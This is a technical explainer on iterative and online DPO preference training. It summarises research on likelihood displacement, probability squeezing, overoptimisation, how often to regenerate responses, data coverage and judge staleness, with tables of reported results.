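The example assumes an estimated reward for every possible response. A real dataset contains only two responses per prompt, or sometimes a few more, and the DPO loss constrains even those only loosely. If training multiplies the probabilities of both responses in a pair by the same factor, the margin and the loss stay the same.

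In their 2024 paper on overoptimisation, Rafailov and colleagues give a small example with three responses to one prompt. One label favours the first response over the second, another favours the second over the first, and the third response appears in no pair. If the reference model gives the first two equal probability, any policy that also does so minimises the loss. A policy that writes each of them half the time is optimal, and so is one that writes each 1 per cent of the time and the third response 98 per cent of the time. They also prove that, under similar conditions, a finite dataset has infinitely many optimal policies that give some probability to responses outside it.

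Unanimous labels cause a different problem because they set no limit on the margin. A log-probability cannot rise above 0, but it can fall without limit. Very large margins must therefore come mostly from lowering the log-probabilities of rejected responses, which shifts probability to other responses.

### Why chosen responses can lose probability too

Yan and colleagues start from the gradient of the loss with respect to the two probabilities, π_c for the chosen response and π_r for the rejected one:

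$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\pi_r}\Big/\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\pi_c} = -\frac{\pi_c}{\pi_r}$$

When the chosen response is 100 times as probable as the rejected one, the loss is 100 times as sensitive to a small change in the rejected response's probability, π_r, as to the same change in the chosen response's probability. As π_r approaches zero, the gradient for the chosen response shrinks to zero in proportion to π_r^β, while the gradient for the rejected response grows without limit. Yan and colleagues conclude that DPO gradually comes to only suppress rejected responses.

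That conclusion depends partly on the choice of units. With respect to log-probabilities, the two gradients have the same size, βσ(−m), and the paper's token-level analysis also finds them on the same scale. The imbalance alone therefore doesn't explain why chosen responses become less probable. The explanation also depends on the chosen and rejected responses being similar. They answer the same prompt and share many words and phrases, so an update that makes one less probable tends to make the other less probable too.

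Yan and colleagues observed this in a toy model, a small network with four prompts and ten responses. The data used four responses as chosen, four as rejected, and left out the other two. Over 500 epochs, the chosen responses first gained probability and then lost it, while the two unseen responses gained. They caution that the toy model exaggerates the effect, because real training usually lasts one epoch and uses each example only a few times. That caveat is weaker for someone who trains repeatedly on one dataset, since each round reuses the same examples.

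In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term *likelihood displacement* for a fall in the probability of chosen responses. They call it benign when the probability moves to equally good responses and catastrophic when it moves to much worse ones. Their simplest experiments train on one prompt with one-token answers. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of it moved harmlessly to variants such as lower-case "yes".

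A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying its hidden state, the list of numbers that summarises the text so far, by that token's vector. A DPO step moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. If each vector had only one component, with a value of 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −1.5 for "Never", then choosing "No" over "Never" would give a difference of 0.5. With a step size of 1, the hidden state would move by 0.5, which would change the score of "Never" by −0.75, that of "No" by −0.5 and that of "Yes" by +0.5. The score of "No" would rise relative to that of "Never", as intended, but the score of "Yes" would rise relative to both.

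For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the hidden states of the two responses in each pair. They sorted the pairs in the UltraFeedback dataset by this score and trained on subsets of 512. Training on subsets with higher scores lowered the probability of the chosen responses more, while training on the least similar pairs raised it. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict this drop in probability.

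The same paper shows that displacement can harm a model that already behaves fairly well, as models usually do at the start of a second round. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to each of a set of unsafe prompts, labelled refusals as better, and trained it with DPO to make it refuse more often. For more than 70 per cent of the prompts both responses were refusals. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. Training on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest similarity scores prevented the fall. The model had written both responses itself, so this failure does not require old data or data from another source.

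A drop in the chosen responses' probability is not a reliable sign of damage. Rafailov and colleagues point out that supervised training on the chosen responses usually comes before DPO, so the reference model already favours them. Training that moves the model away from the reference therefore tends to lower their probability. In their runs, the win rate at first rose as the chosen responses' probability dropped, and fell only after it had dropped much further.

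### Where the lost probability goes

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, attribute much of the lost probability to the *squeezing effect*. It results from the softmax, the function that turns a model's token scores into probabilities. After the two responses diverge, training at each position in the rejected response mainly lowers the probability of the token that response contains. A gradient step reduces that token's score and raises every other token's score in proportion to its current probability, so the most probable of those other tokens gains most.

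Here is one step of size 1 for four tokens, with probabilities in per cent:

| Token | Before | After a step against D | After a step against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60.0 | 68.3 | 80.9 |
| B | 30.0 | 25.3 | 11.0 |
| C | 9.0 | 6.2 | 7.3 |
| D | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The step against D lowers D by less than 1 point, yet A gains 8.3 points, nearly all from B and C. When the step is against B, a token that the policy often writes, A gains 21 points, 19 of them from B. Repeated training on old pairs pushes rejected responses towards D's low probability, where each further step mainly strengthens whatever the policy already preferred. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a longer treatment of the same analysis, gives this as a reason why DPO does better on the policy's own responses, which start out more probable.

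Ren and Sutherland tested the prediction on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 pairs from each of two datasets. During eight epochs of DPO, the chosen responses, the rejected ones and rephrased versions of both all became less probable. To find where that probability went, they summed the log-probabilities of the most probable token at each position of the chosen response. The sum rose from −113 to −63. These tokens need not form a good answer, and such a sharply peaked distribution makes repeated phrases more likely. Ren and Sutherland warn that iterative DPO could compound the effect, but they did not run it.

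As a remedy, they propose including the rejected responses in the supervised training that precedes DPO, so that these responses are no longer improbable when DPO begins. With ChatGPT as evaluator, the resulting policy beat the ordinary one in 65 per cent of comparisons after two epochs of DPO, 69 per cent after four and 67 per cent after six. With Claude as evaluator, the win rates were much lower, at 52, 60 and 54 per cent. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes the problem to updates against rejected responses, which grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most steeply. It reduces the effect with an optimiser that penalises steep curvature.

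Removing the updates against rejected responses altogether would probably be a mistake. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the two halves of the DPO gradient and finds that, later in training, the half acting on rejected responses improves performance on inputs unlike the training data. This may be part of why DPO generalises better than supervised training on the chosen responses alone.

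### Overoptimisation within a single epoch

Rafailov and colleagues ran the most systematic early test of whether these mechanisms lower measured quality. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC). SLiC stops raising a margin once it reaches 1. They tried seven values of β for each combination of model size and loss, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

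For all three losses, the win rate rose, peaked and then declined as β fell and the policy moved further from the reference model. If the β/k result holds approximately for real training, this sweep also suggests that extra rounds on the same pairs would move the policy along the same curve and eventually past the peak. Rafailov and colleagues didn't test that directly, since every run was a single epoch with a fixed reference model.

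Most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs with a weak penalty on KL divergence scored best after only 25 per cent of the epoch, then got worse as the divergence kept growing. The policy can therefore overoptimise before it sees any pair twice. A developer who saves a checkpoint only at the end of each round could miss the best model from the first round.

The decline depended on both model size and the loss function. The 1-billion-parameter models deteriorated almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. This fits IPO's design, since its squared error lowers margins that have grown too large. Correcting for response length changed the shape of the curves but did not remove the decline, so the policies were exploiting more than a preference for long summaries.

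Neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward (how often it ranks the chosen response above the rejected one) was a useful warning sign. For DPO and SLiC, accuracy had almost no relation to the win rate. For IPO, the relation was weakly positive, but only because larger models did better on both measures.

### Better ranking, worse text

In *ECHO* (October 2026), Li, Javanmardi and colleagues found a stronger disconnect between ranking accuracy and output quality. They trained 17 Llama-2 policies on UltraFeedback with various losses and measured how accurately each ranked unseen pairs. They then had an external reward model compare one sample from each policy with one from the base model on 300 prompts. Policies that ranked pairs more accurately tended to have lower win rates, with a rank correlation of −0.78 under this reward model and −0.79 under a second.

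The correlation mixes different losses, so it cannot show what happens as one DPO run continues. Six pairs of runs provide more direct evidence, because the runs in each pair use the same loss and dataset and differ only in the number of epochs. Four of the pairs use SimPO, which averages the log-probability over the tokens of a response and has no reference model. The per-token ranking loss also averages over tokens, but in this comparison it includes a reference model.

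| Loss and starting model | Ranking accuracy, 3 → 9 epochs | External win rate, 3 → 9 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, Llama-2-7B | 0.63 → 0.64 | 68% → 66% |
| Per-token ranking, Llama-2-7B | 0.68 → 0.71 | 26% → 17% |
| SimPO with a small adapter, Llama-2-7B | 0.67 → 0.73 | 7% → 6% |
| SimPO on all parameters, Llama-2-7B | 0.70 → 0.76 | 10% → 7% |
| SimPO on all parameters, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.78 → 0.79 | 13% → 3% |
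| SimPO, Llama-3-8B after supervised training | 0.67 → 0.75 | 63% → 34% |

Ranking accuracy rose and the win rate fell in all six cases. With 300 prompts, only the falls of 9, 10 and 29 points exceed the sampling noise. For standard DPO, Li and colleagues found no measurable gain and no clear harm from tripling the number of epochs.

In the extreme case, the policy can collapse into generating degenerate text. In their main experiment, Li and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with the per-token ranking loss, without a reference model, on lists of four driving decisions. The policy picked the best decision on unseen lists 99.5 per cent of the time, but 96 per cent of the texts it generated were degenerate, and almost all of these repeated the meaningless fragment "textt". With the same loss, 14 of 17 base models collapsed within six times the basic training budget.

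Li and colleagues trace the collapse to a shift in the final hidden state that is nearly the same at every position and for both chosen and rejected responses. In four collapsed runs, this shift lowered the log-probability of both kinds of response by 15 to 65 per token, but changed the difference between them by only 0.2 to 2.7. The shift therefore has little effect on a loss based on that difference, but it raises the score of one token above that of every sensible alternative. When Li and colleagues subtracted half of the shift's effect on the token scores during generation, the share of degenerate outputs on 60 prompts fell from 100 per cent to zero, which is good evidence that the shift causes the collapse.

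DPO avoided this because its gradient fades sooner. Li and colleagues assume that a logistic loss has practically stopped affecting training at a margin of 5, where the gradient weight is about 1 per cent of its starting value. DPO adds up log-probabilities over the whole response, so at β = 0.1 and an average of 182 tokens, it reaches that margin when the log-ratios of the two responses differ by 5/(0.1 × 182), or about 0.27 per token. The required difference is about 42 for the per-token ranking loss and 2.4 for SimPO.

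Adding a reference model to the per-token loss did not prevent the collapse. But the DPO runs kept the base model as their reference throughout, so they are weak evidence about a loop that replaces it each round. Each replacement would let the policy move by up to another 0.27 per token before the gradient faded. After nine rounds the total could reach about 2.5, roughly the level at which SimPO training damaged the model.

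## Deciding how often to generate fresh responses

Generating new responses between rounds avoids the problems of training repeatedly on one dataset, but the new pairs start to go out of date with the first gradient step. The developer limits this by setting the refresh interval s, measured in training steps. A short interval keeps the pairs close to what the policy currently writes, while a long one is more efficient because the generating model can write thousands of responses in parallel without waiting for new weights.

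### How drift weakens a pair

If training lowers the log-probability of each token in a 300-token response by 0.05, each token becomes only about 5 per cent less probable. But the log-probability of the whole response falls by 300 × 0.05 = 15, which makes the policy e^15, or about 3.3 million, times less likely to write it. Any single response of that length was already improbable, but the probabilities of similar responses tend to fall together. If a style of answer made up half of the policy's output at the start of the round, and every response in that style became this much less likely, the style would practically disappear.

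A label on two such responses still ranks them correctly, but the policy learns little from it about the answers it gives now. DPO does not discount the pair. If both responses have become three million times less likely, the margin is still 0 and the pair keeps its full starting weight. In principle, one could multiply each response's contribution by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the model wrote it. That ratio would be 0.0000003 for each of these responses and 3.3 million for one whose tokens had each gained 0.05 in log-probability, so a few responses would dominate the average.

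Real drift can be much larger than 0.05 per token. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, trained two Pythia models, with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, using DPO for one epoch on summaries of at most 53 tokens. The KL divergence from the reference model reached 45 for the smaller model and 69 for the larger. On the summaries that the trained policies wrote, the average log-ratio per token was therefore at least 0.85 for the smaller model and 1.3 for the larger. A dataset written by the reference model would almost never contain summaries like these.

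### What the data have to cover

Song and colleagues use the idea of coverage to explain why online reinforcement learning can outperform offline DPO. They assume that the reference model wrote the training pairs. *Global coverage* then means that a single constant limits how much more probable any response can be under any policy than under the reference model:

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C_{\text{glo}} \quad\text{for every policy } \pi$$

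For any response, "every policy" includes one that always writes it, so the reference model must give every possible response a probability of at least 1/C_glo. A language model gives every string some probability, but C_glo is enormous. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^1500 possible responses of 300 tokens. Their probabilities can sum to at most one, so C_glo must be at least 10^1500.

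*Local coverage* imposes the same kind of limit, with a constant C_loc, only on policies within a given KL divergence of the reference model. Let J be the RLHF objective, the expected true reward minus β times the KL divergence, and let ε be the mean squared error of the learned reward on responses from the reference model. The two guarantees are:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{DPO}})=O\big(C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big), \qquad J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{RL}})=O\big(C_{\text{loc}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big)$$

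The online result also assumes that the reward model's scores stay between −R and R. The policy that maximises the learned reward minus the KL penalty must score at least as well on that objective as the reference model, whose penalty is zero. The policy's reward can exceed the reference model's by at most 2R, so its KL divergence from the reference model cannot exceed 2R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 20. DPO has no such limit because its implicit reward is unbounded.

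The DPO loss can let probability move to responses outside the data even when the implicit reward is nearly right for those in the data. Suppose that there are three possible responses, β = 1, and the reference model writes the first two half the time each and never writes the third. Let the true rewards be such that the best policy writes the first response 60 per cent of the time and the second 40 per cent. Now consider a policy whose implicit reward is too low by 0.1 for both:

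| | Reference model | Best policy | A policy that also minimises the DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.543 |
| Response 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.362 |
| Response 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.095 |

The two errors cancel in the margin, so the DPO loss is at its minimum, and the mean squared error of the implicit reward is only 0.01. Yet the policy generates the third response almost a tenth of the time, although the data contain no information about it, and the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is infinite. Online reinforcement learning would penalise the third response as soon as the policy generated it, because it estimates the KL penalty from the policy's own samples.

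Song and colleagues leave methods that label new responses during training to future work, so their theorems do not directly cover repeated DPO. The example still suggests how a fresh round would help. If the policy generated two new responses per prompt, about 18 per cent of the pairs would include the third response, and the judge could mark it down.

Neither bound predicts how well a real run will do. Local coverage can also involve a huge constant, since a policy with a KL divergence of 20 can write, 10 per cent of the time, a response that the reference model almost never writes. DPO can also do better than its bound suggests, because the probabilities of different responses depend on shared parameters. Song and colleagues give an example in which the features of one response lie halfway between those of two others. A DPO step that prefers this middle response to the one on its left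 also raises the probability of the one on its right, even though that response appears in no pair. This helps if the unseen response is the best of the three and does harm if it is the worst, and the developer can find out which only by collecting new data.

Part of the benefit of fresh responses may not require labels. Song and colleagues propose Hybrid Preference Optimisation (HyPO), which trains on the old pairs with the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty estimated on unlabelled responses from the current policy. For the larger Pythia model on summaries, HyPO lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate from 44.4 to 50.5 per cent, averaged over three seeds. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate was 30.7 per cent with HyPO and 28.4 with DPO, a difference within the noise.

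### Whether coverage explains the gap

If coverage were the whole explanation, a developer could collect a broad enough dataset once and never refresh it. Tang and colleagues tested this idea and four others. They trained T5 policies with 770 million parameters on four public preference datasets, using the IPO loss. In place of human judgement, they used a preference model with 11 billion parameters. They used a smaller preference model, trained on the larger one's labels, to judge the online policy's responses. They compared win rates at equal KL divergence from the starting model. Online training reached a higher peak win rate than offline training on all four datasets, even though they tuned the settings only for the offline runs.

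| Possible reason for the gap | Test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Online training sees a wider range of responses | Save every pair from an online run, shuffle them and train offline | Little improvement, except on the Chat Arena dataset |
| The offline responses are poor | Train offline on pairs written by the finished online policy | Only slightly better than the starting model |
| An offline policy is worse at ranking pairs than a preference model | Compare ranking accuracy with win rate | It is worse at ranking, but better ranking did not go with a higher win rate |
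| The IPO loss suits offline data badly | Use supervised training on the better response of each pair | The gap remained, except on Chat Arena |
| The policy is too small | Use policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly but remained |

The shuffling test is the most informative evidence about the refresh interval. Training on the saved pairs in their original order reproduced the online run, as expected. Shuffling them slightly made no difference, but shuffling them thoroughly removed most of the advantage, even though the pairs were the same. A pair is therefore most useful around the time when the policy would write similar responses.

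This shows that broad coverage alone was not enough in practice, which is compatible with the coverage theory because the theory concerns what the data must contain for a guarantee. Coverage mattered more in two variants. With the supervised loss, the shuffled pairs worked about as well as online training, and with larger policies they closed much of the gap on two of the three datasets tested. Some of the online runs' lead may also come from the separate preference model.

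Tang and colleagues then varied which models wrote the two responses. Pairs with at least one response from the starting model worked better than pairs from two later policies, one taken after 800 steps of online training and the other after 4,000. The responses in the later pairs differed greatly in quality, but the policy being trained seemed unable to learn from that difference when both responses were so unlike its own.

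### Stale samples and reused samples

A developer can lengthen the refresh interval in two ways. One is to generate a large batch and use each response once, so that the later ones are stale by the time the policy trains on them. The other is to generate a small batch and train on it several times. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested the two separately, using reinforcement learning and supervised methods instead of DPO.

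Stale samples slowed learning when the starting policy rarely wrote good responses. In one task the reward favoured the shortest possible responses. Each update used 64 samples, and PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in classic RLHF, improved faster when it collected 64 or 128 samples at a time than when it collected 192 or 256. Even samples only two or three updates old therefore slowed learning noticeably. In another task the reward favoured responses of average length, which the policy already wrote often, and batch size hardly mattered. On simulated human preferences, larger batches again led to lower rewards.

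Moderate reuse did less damage. PPO learned about as well with eight passes over each batch as with one. For supervised training on the best of several samples, two passes were better than one, but many passes were harmful. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the difference to PPO ignoring samples whose probability has changed too much since the policy generated them. Supervised training has no such limit, and it pulls the policy back towards the older version that generated the samples.

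Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Asynchronous RLHF* that online DPO tolerates stale responses better than PPO, even though DPO also lacks PPO's limit. They trained Pythia models for 256 updates to summarise Reddit posts, generating enough responses for N updates at a time, with N between 1 and 64, and used a larger reward model as the gold standard. PPO did best of all the methods at N = 1 but deteriorated quickly as N grew. Online DPO kept much more of its performance, and at N = 64 it was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount.

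A run of 256 updates with N = 64 has only four batches of responses, much like a four-round loop of iterative DPO. The usual loop is therefore at the stale end of the range that Noukhovitch and colleagues tested. Supervised training on the better of two responses also deteriorated, so having two responses per prompt does not explain online DPO's tolerance of staleness. Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest that the tolerance comes from the contrast between the responses in the loss. Larger policies also tolerated more staleness. With 2.8 billion parameters, even the run at N = 64 ended close to the best result, whereas with 410 million, the runs at N = 16 and 32 ended far from it. A larger reward model did not have this effect.

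For PPO, runs with different values of N followed roughly the same curve of win rate against KL divergence, but those trained on staler responses had moved less far along it. If the same holds for DPO, more frequent refreshes would reach a given quality sooner without changing the point on the curve at which the policy starts to exploit the judge's errors. If gains were fading because of overoptimisation, refreshing more often would then only make them fade sooner.

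A small amount of staleness can also save time. Noukhovitch and colleagues ran generation and training simultaneously on separate processors, so each update used responses from the previous version of the policy. The final results matched those of fully on-policy training, and training finished about 25 per cent faster for the largest Pythia model and about 40 per cent faster for a chat model based on Llama 3.1 8B.

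### From no refresh to a refresh at every step

Lanchantin and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of refresh intervals for DPO. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on mathematics, with an answer checker as judge, and on chat prompts, with a reward model as judge. The table gives accuracy on two mathematics tests and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, all in per cent.

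| Refresh interval | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 |
| Never (offline) | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 |
| s = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | Unstable |
| s = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 |
| s = 5 | Not tested | Not tested | 78.7 |
| s = 1 (online) | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 |

In mathematics, refreshing the responses every 100 steps brought the full benefit. The three refreshed runs differ by at most 1.7 points on Math500, about one standard error, while the offline run is 3.5 to 5.2 points behind them. NuminaMath, with 1,980 test problems, gives a clearer result. The offline run is about three points behind, and the refreshed runs are within 0.3 points of each other. The standard errors measure variation from sampling answers, not variation between training runs.

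The gap in chat is much larger, but staleness is probably not the only cause. The chat runs used 1,000 prompts for 1,500 steps with 32 prompts per step, which amounts to 48 passes. The refreshed runs had new responses to the same prompts, while the offline run trained on the same pairs up to 48 times. Lanchantin and colleagues picked the best checkpoint by a held-out reward, which limits the damage from repetition but does not remove it. Among the refreshed runs, s = 5 did worse than both s = 1 and s = 10, so the order probably reflects randomness in training more than any effect of the interval.

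They also tried s = 100 on chat but found it too unstable with their settings. One likely reason is that β was 0.01 for chat and 0.1 for mathematics. With β ten times smaller, the policy's log-ratios can move ten times as far on each batch before the gradient fades. A hundred steps also amounted to about three passes through the chat prompts. An interval that works at one β or dataset size may be too long at another, so it is safer to choose the interval by measuring drift. Every few steps, a developer can score a sample of the round's responses with the current policy and check how much their log-probability has changed since they were generated.

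Frequent refreshes did not stop the policy from losing entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens. In mathematics, average entropy fell sharply in every refreshed run. The offline run showed no such fall, but Lanchantin and colleagues measured its entropy on responses that the current policy had not written, so they could have missed one. Rewarding high entropy did not reliably keep it stable. As entropy falls, responses to the same prompt become more alike, so new samples provide less to compare. Entropy fell less in chat training, perhaps because reward-model scores distinguish between responses that an answer checker would treat as equally correct.

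Response length could also collapse. When the online mathematics run kept its original reference model, its responses became extremely short and its validation reward fell. Updating the reference model along with the generating model made this less likely. Early in training, the policy's shorter answers were more often correct than its longer ones, and Lanchantin and colleagues think that an unstable run exaggerates this pattern until the answers are too short to contain the reasoning. In chat, where the reward model gave long answers higher scores, responses grew longer instead. Training often diverged suddenly in both tasks. Raising epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimiser that limits its steps when gradients are tiny, made this rarer.

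Fresh responses did seem to reduce one problem of fixed datasets, the fall in the log-probability of chosen responses. This log-probability did not fall substantially in the refreshed mathematics runs, and adding a term to raise it brought no benefit. But refreshing keeps the data up to date only for the prompts used in training. For example, the online chat run lowered accuracy on Math500 from 47.4 to 35.0 per cent.

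### When the policy's own responses are too weak

All of this favours on-policy pairs, but they contain only responses the policy can generate. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, trained three models for two rounds, using either existing UltraFeedback responses (off-policy) or the model's own (on-policy) in each round. PairRM labelled all the pairs. The table shows length-controlled win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2.0.

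| Round 1, then round 2 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B after supervised training | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Off-policy | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| On-policy | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Off-policy, off-policy | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Off-policy, on-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| On-policy, off-policy | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| On-policy, on-policy | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

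Phi-2's win rate fell with on-policy pairs in two of three comparisons and rose slightly with off-policy pairs in all three. These results are weak evidence because every change was smaller than the roughly 2.1 points needed for statistical significance at win rates near 5 per cent.

Zephyr is a better example. In the first round, off-policy pairs beat on-policy pairs by 7 points, nearly four standard errors. In the second, after an off-policy first round, on-policy pairs were better by 9.5 points. Training off-policy first and on-policy second reached 33.3 per cent, while two on-policy rounds reached only 19.2. A developer who had trained Zephyr on its own responses in both rounds might have blamed fading gains for the low score, when the problem was the choice of data in round 1.

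Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages of training. In the first, preference injection, the policy rarely writes good responses and needs varied examples to learn what the judge prefers. In the second, preference fine-tuning, it can already write good responses and benefits more from high-quality pairs. To separate the effect of quality from that of who wrote the data, they also trained Zephyr on responses by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which were better than the UltraFeedback responses but less varied. In the first round, the Llama responses added 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback. After an off-policy round, the Llama responses added 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for more UltraFeedback pairs and 12.5 for Zephyr's own responses.

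The same paper proposes a test to decide which data to use. For each prompt, the judge compares each of two responses from the policy with each of two from the existing dataset, making four comparisons. If the policy's responses win more than half, the developer should use on-policy pairs. Before training, they won 62 per cent for Llama-3, 40 per cent for Zephyr and 23 per cent for Phi-2. The test picked the better data source in eight of the nine comparisons in the table, missing only Zephyr after an on-policy round, although several of the differences are too small to be strong evidence. The test needs no training, and it measures whether the judge prefers the policy's responses to the existing ones, which is simpler than identifying a stage.

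### The quality of the chosen response

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) compare how the quality of the chosen and rejected responses affects performance. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 42,000 UltraFeedback prompts, each with five responses ranked by a reward model. When the worst response was always rejected, improving the chosen one from second-worst to best raised the length-controlled win rate, averaged over three runs, from 25.8 to 36.5 per cent. Changing the rejected response while always choosing the best one moved this average only between 33.6 and 36.5 per cent.

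They also derive a formula for the ideal policy that does not depend on the Bradley-Terry model. If π_c and π_r are the distributions from which the dataset draws its chosen and rejected responses independently, then:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \left(\frac{\pi_c(y\mid x)}{\pi_r(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Training raises the probability of responses that are more common among the chosen than the rejected. With β = 1 and rejected responses drawn from the reference model, the formula reduces to π_c, the distribution of chosen responses, so the policy learns to write exactly like them and no better.

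This matters for a loop that refreshes only one side of the pairs, for instance by keeping expert answers as the chosen responses and sampling the rejected ones from the current policy. When β is small and margins are near zero, every pair has a weight of about 0.5. The part of the gradient that comes from the rejected responses is then roughly proportional to an average that is always zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y\nabla\pi(y\mid x)=\nabla 1=0$$

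The remaining training signal is mostly supervised training on the chosen responses, plus a weak pull towards the reference model. Pan and colleagues confirmed this by experiment. Refreshing the rejected responses gave a win rate of 37.6 per cent, close to the 35.8 per cent from plain supervised training on the same chosen responses. When the policy generates both responses, by contrast, the chosen one is better than a typical sample because the judge picked it over the other. Sampling more responses per prompt improves the best one further.

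Drift still matters under this account. Tang and colleagues trained offline on pairs from a strong online policy, whose chosen responses were presumably very good, and their policy barely improved. The chosen response has to be better than what the policy usually writes, but close enough to it for the policy to learn from. Both sides agree that a large difference in quality between the two responses does little by itself. When Pan and colleagues widened that difference without changing the chosen responses, they gained only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

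If the starting model is weak, the evidence favours training it first on varied responses from better models, then on its own responses in later rounds. A model that already writes better answers than those in the dataset can start with its own.

### Mixing pairs and choosing what to compare

A developer does not have to switch completely from old pairs to new ones. Pan and colleagues mixed rejected responses written by the policy into an off-policy dataset:

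| Share of on-policy data | Win rate with good chosen responses, % | Win rate with poor chosen responses, % |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34.5 | 25.8 |
| 10% | 39.4 | 27.7 |
| 20% | 39.2 | 27.4 |

When the chosen responses were good, a 10 per cent share of on-policy data added 4.9 points, and doubling the share added nothing more. When they were poor, the gain was less than 2 points. Accuracy on GSM8K also rose slightly in both cases, but scores on a test of truthfulness fell by about 2 points when the chosen responses were good. The theory does not explain the gain, which is surprisingly large given that refreshing all the rejected responses was nearly equivalent to supervised training. Pan and colleagues did not test larger shares in this experiment, and they warn that using too much on-policy data can make training unstable.

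A single pair can also mix responses from different policies. Tang and colleagues found that pairing a response from the starting model with one from a policy trained for 800 steps worked about as well as using the original dataset, though the better option varied by task. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to compare responses from different distributions. It studies a simplified case with a separate parameter for each response, rewards between 0 and 1, and exact gradients. It measures error as δ, the gap between two responses' true difference in reward and their difference in implicit reward.

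When both responses come from a uniform distribution, the error after T updates is at most 0.588^T. Their mixed sampler draws some pairs uniformly. For the others, it draws one response from a distribution tilted towards high implicit reward and the other from one tilted towards low implicit reward. The limit on the error then becomes:

$$|\delta_T|\le 0.611^{\,2^T-1}$$

After five updates, the limits are 0.07 for uniform sampling and about 0.0000002 for the mixed sampler. They differ because the logistic function flattens when two rewards are far apart. The gradient for such a pair is small even if the policy has misjudged the difference in reward, so uniform sampling corrects the error slowly. The mixed sampler compensates by drawing these pairs more often.

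The guarantee is much weaker when gradients are noisy, as they are in any real run. The error of a mixed sampler falls quickly at first, but Shi and colleagues can only show that it ends within 14 times the noise level. In practice, they imitate the sampler by combining the token scores of the policy and the reference model during generation. They report improvements of 7.4 per cent over ordinary DPO on a safety dataset and 5.4 per cent on general prompts.

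## Choosing the judge that labels the pairs

Fresh responses help only if the judge labels them correctly. A judge that was accurate in the first round can mislabel pairs in later rounds, because the policy's responses become less like those the judge was trained on, and because the differences between responses can become too small for the judge to detect.

### How a fixed judge goes stale

A reward model learns from comparisons between responses, usually written by the starting model or by other models. Suppose the best answers to a set of prompts are about 300 words long, and quality falls as answers get shorter or longer than that. If the comparisons cover only answers of 100 to 200 words, a simple reward model learns that longer is better, which is true in that range. A policy trained on its labels writes longer answers each round, and once both answers in a pair exceed 300 words, the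 reward model labels the longer, worse one as better. Adding more comparisons of short answers would only strengthen the rule, because longer answers are better in that range.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) make a general version of this argument in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, so training finds the best approximation for the responses in the training data. Once the policy has changed, a different approximation would usually fit the new responses better, no matter how many comparisons of the old responses the developer has.

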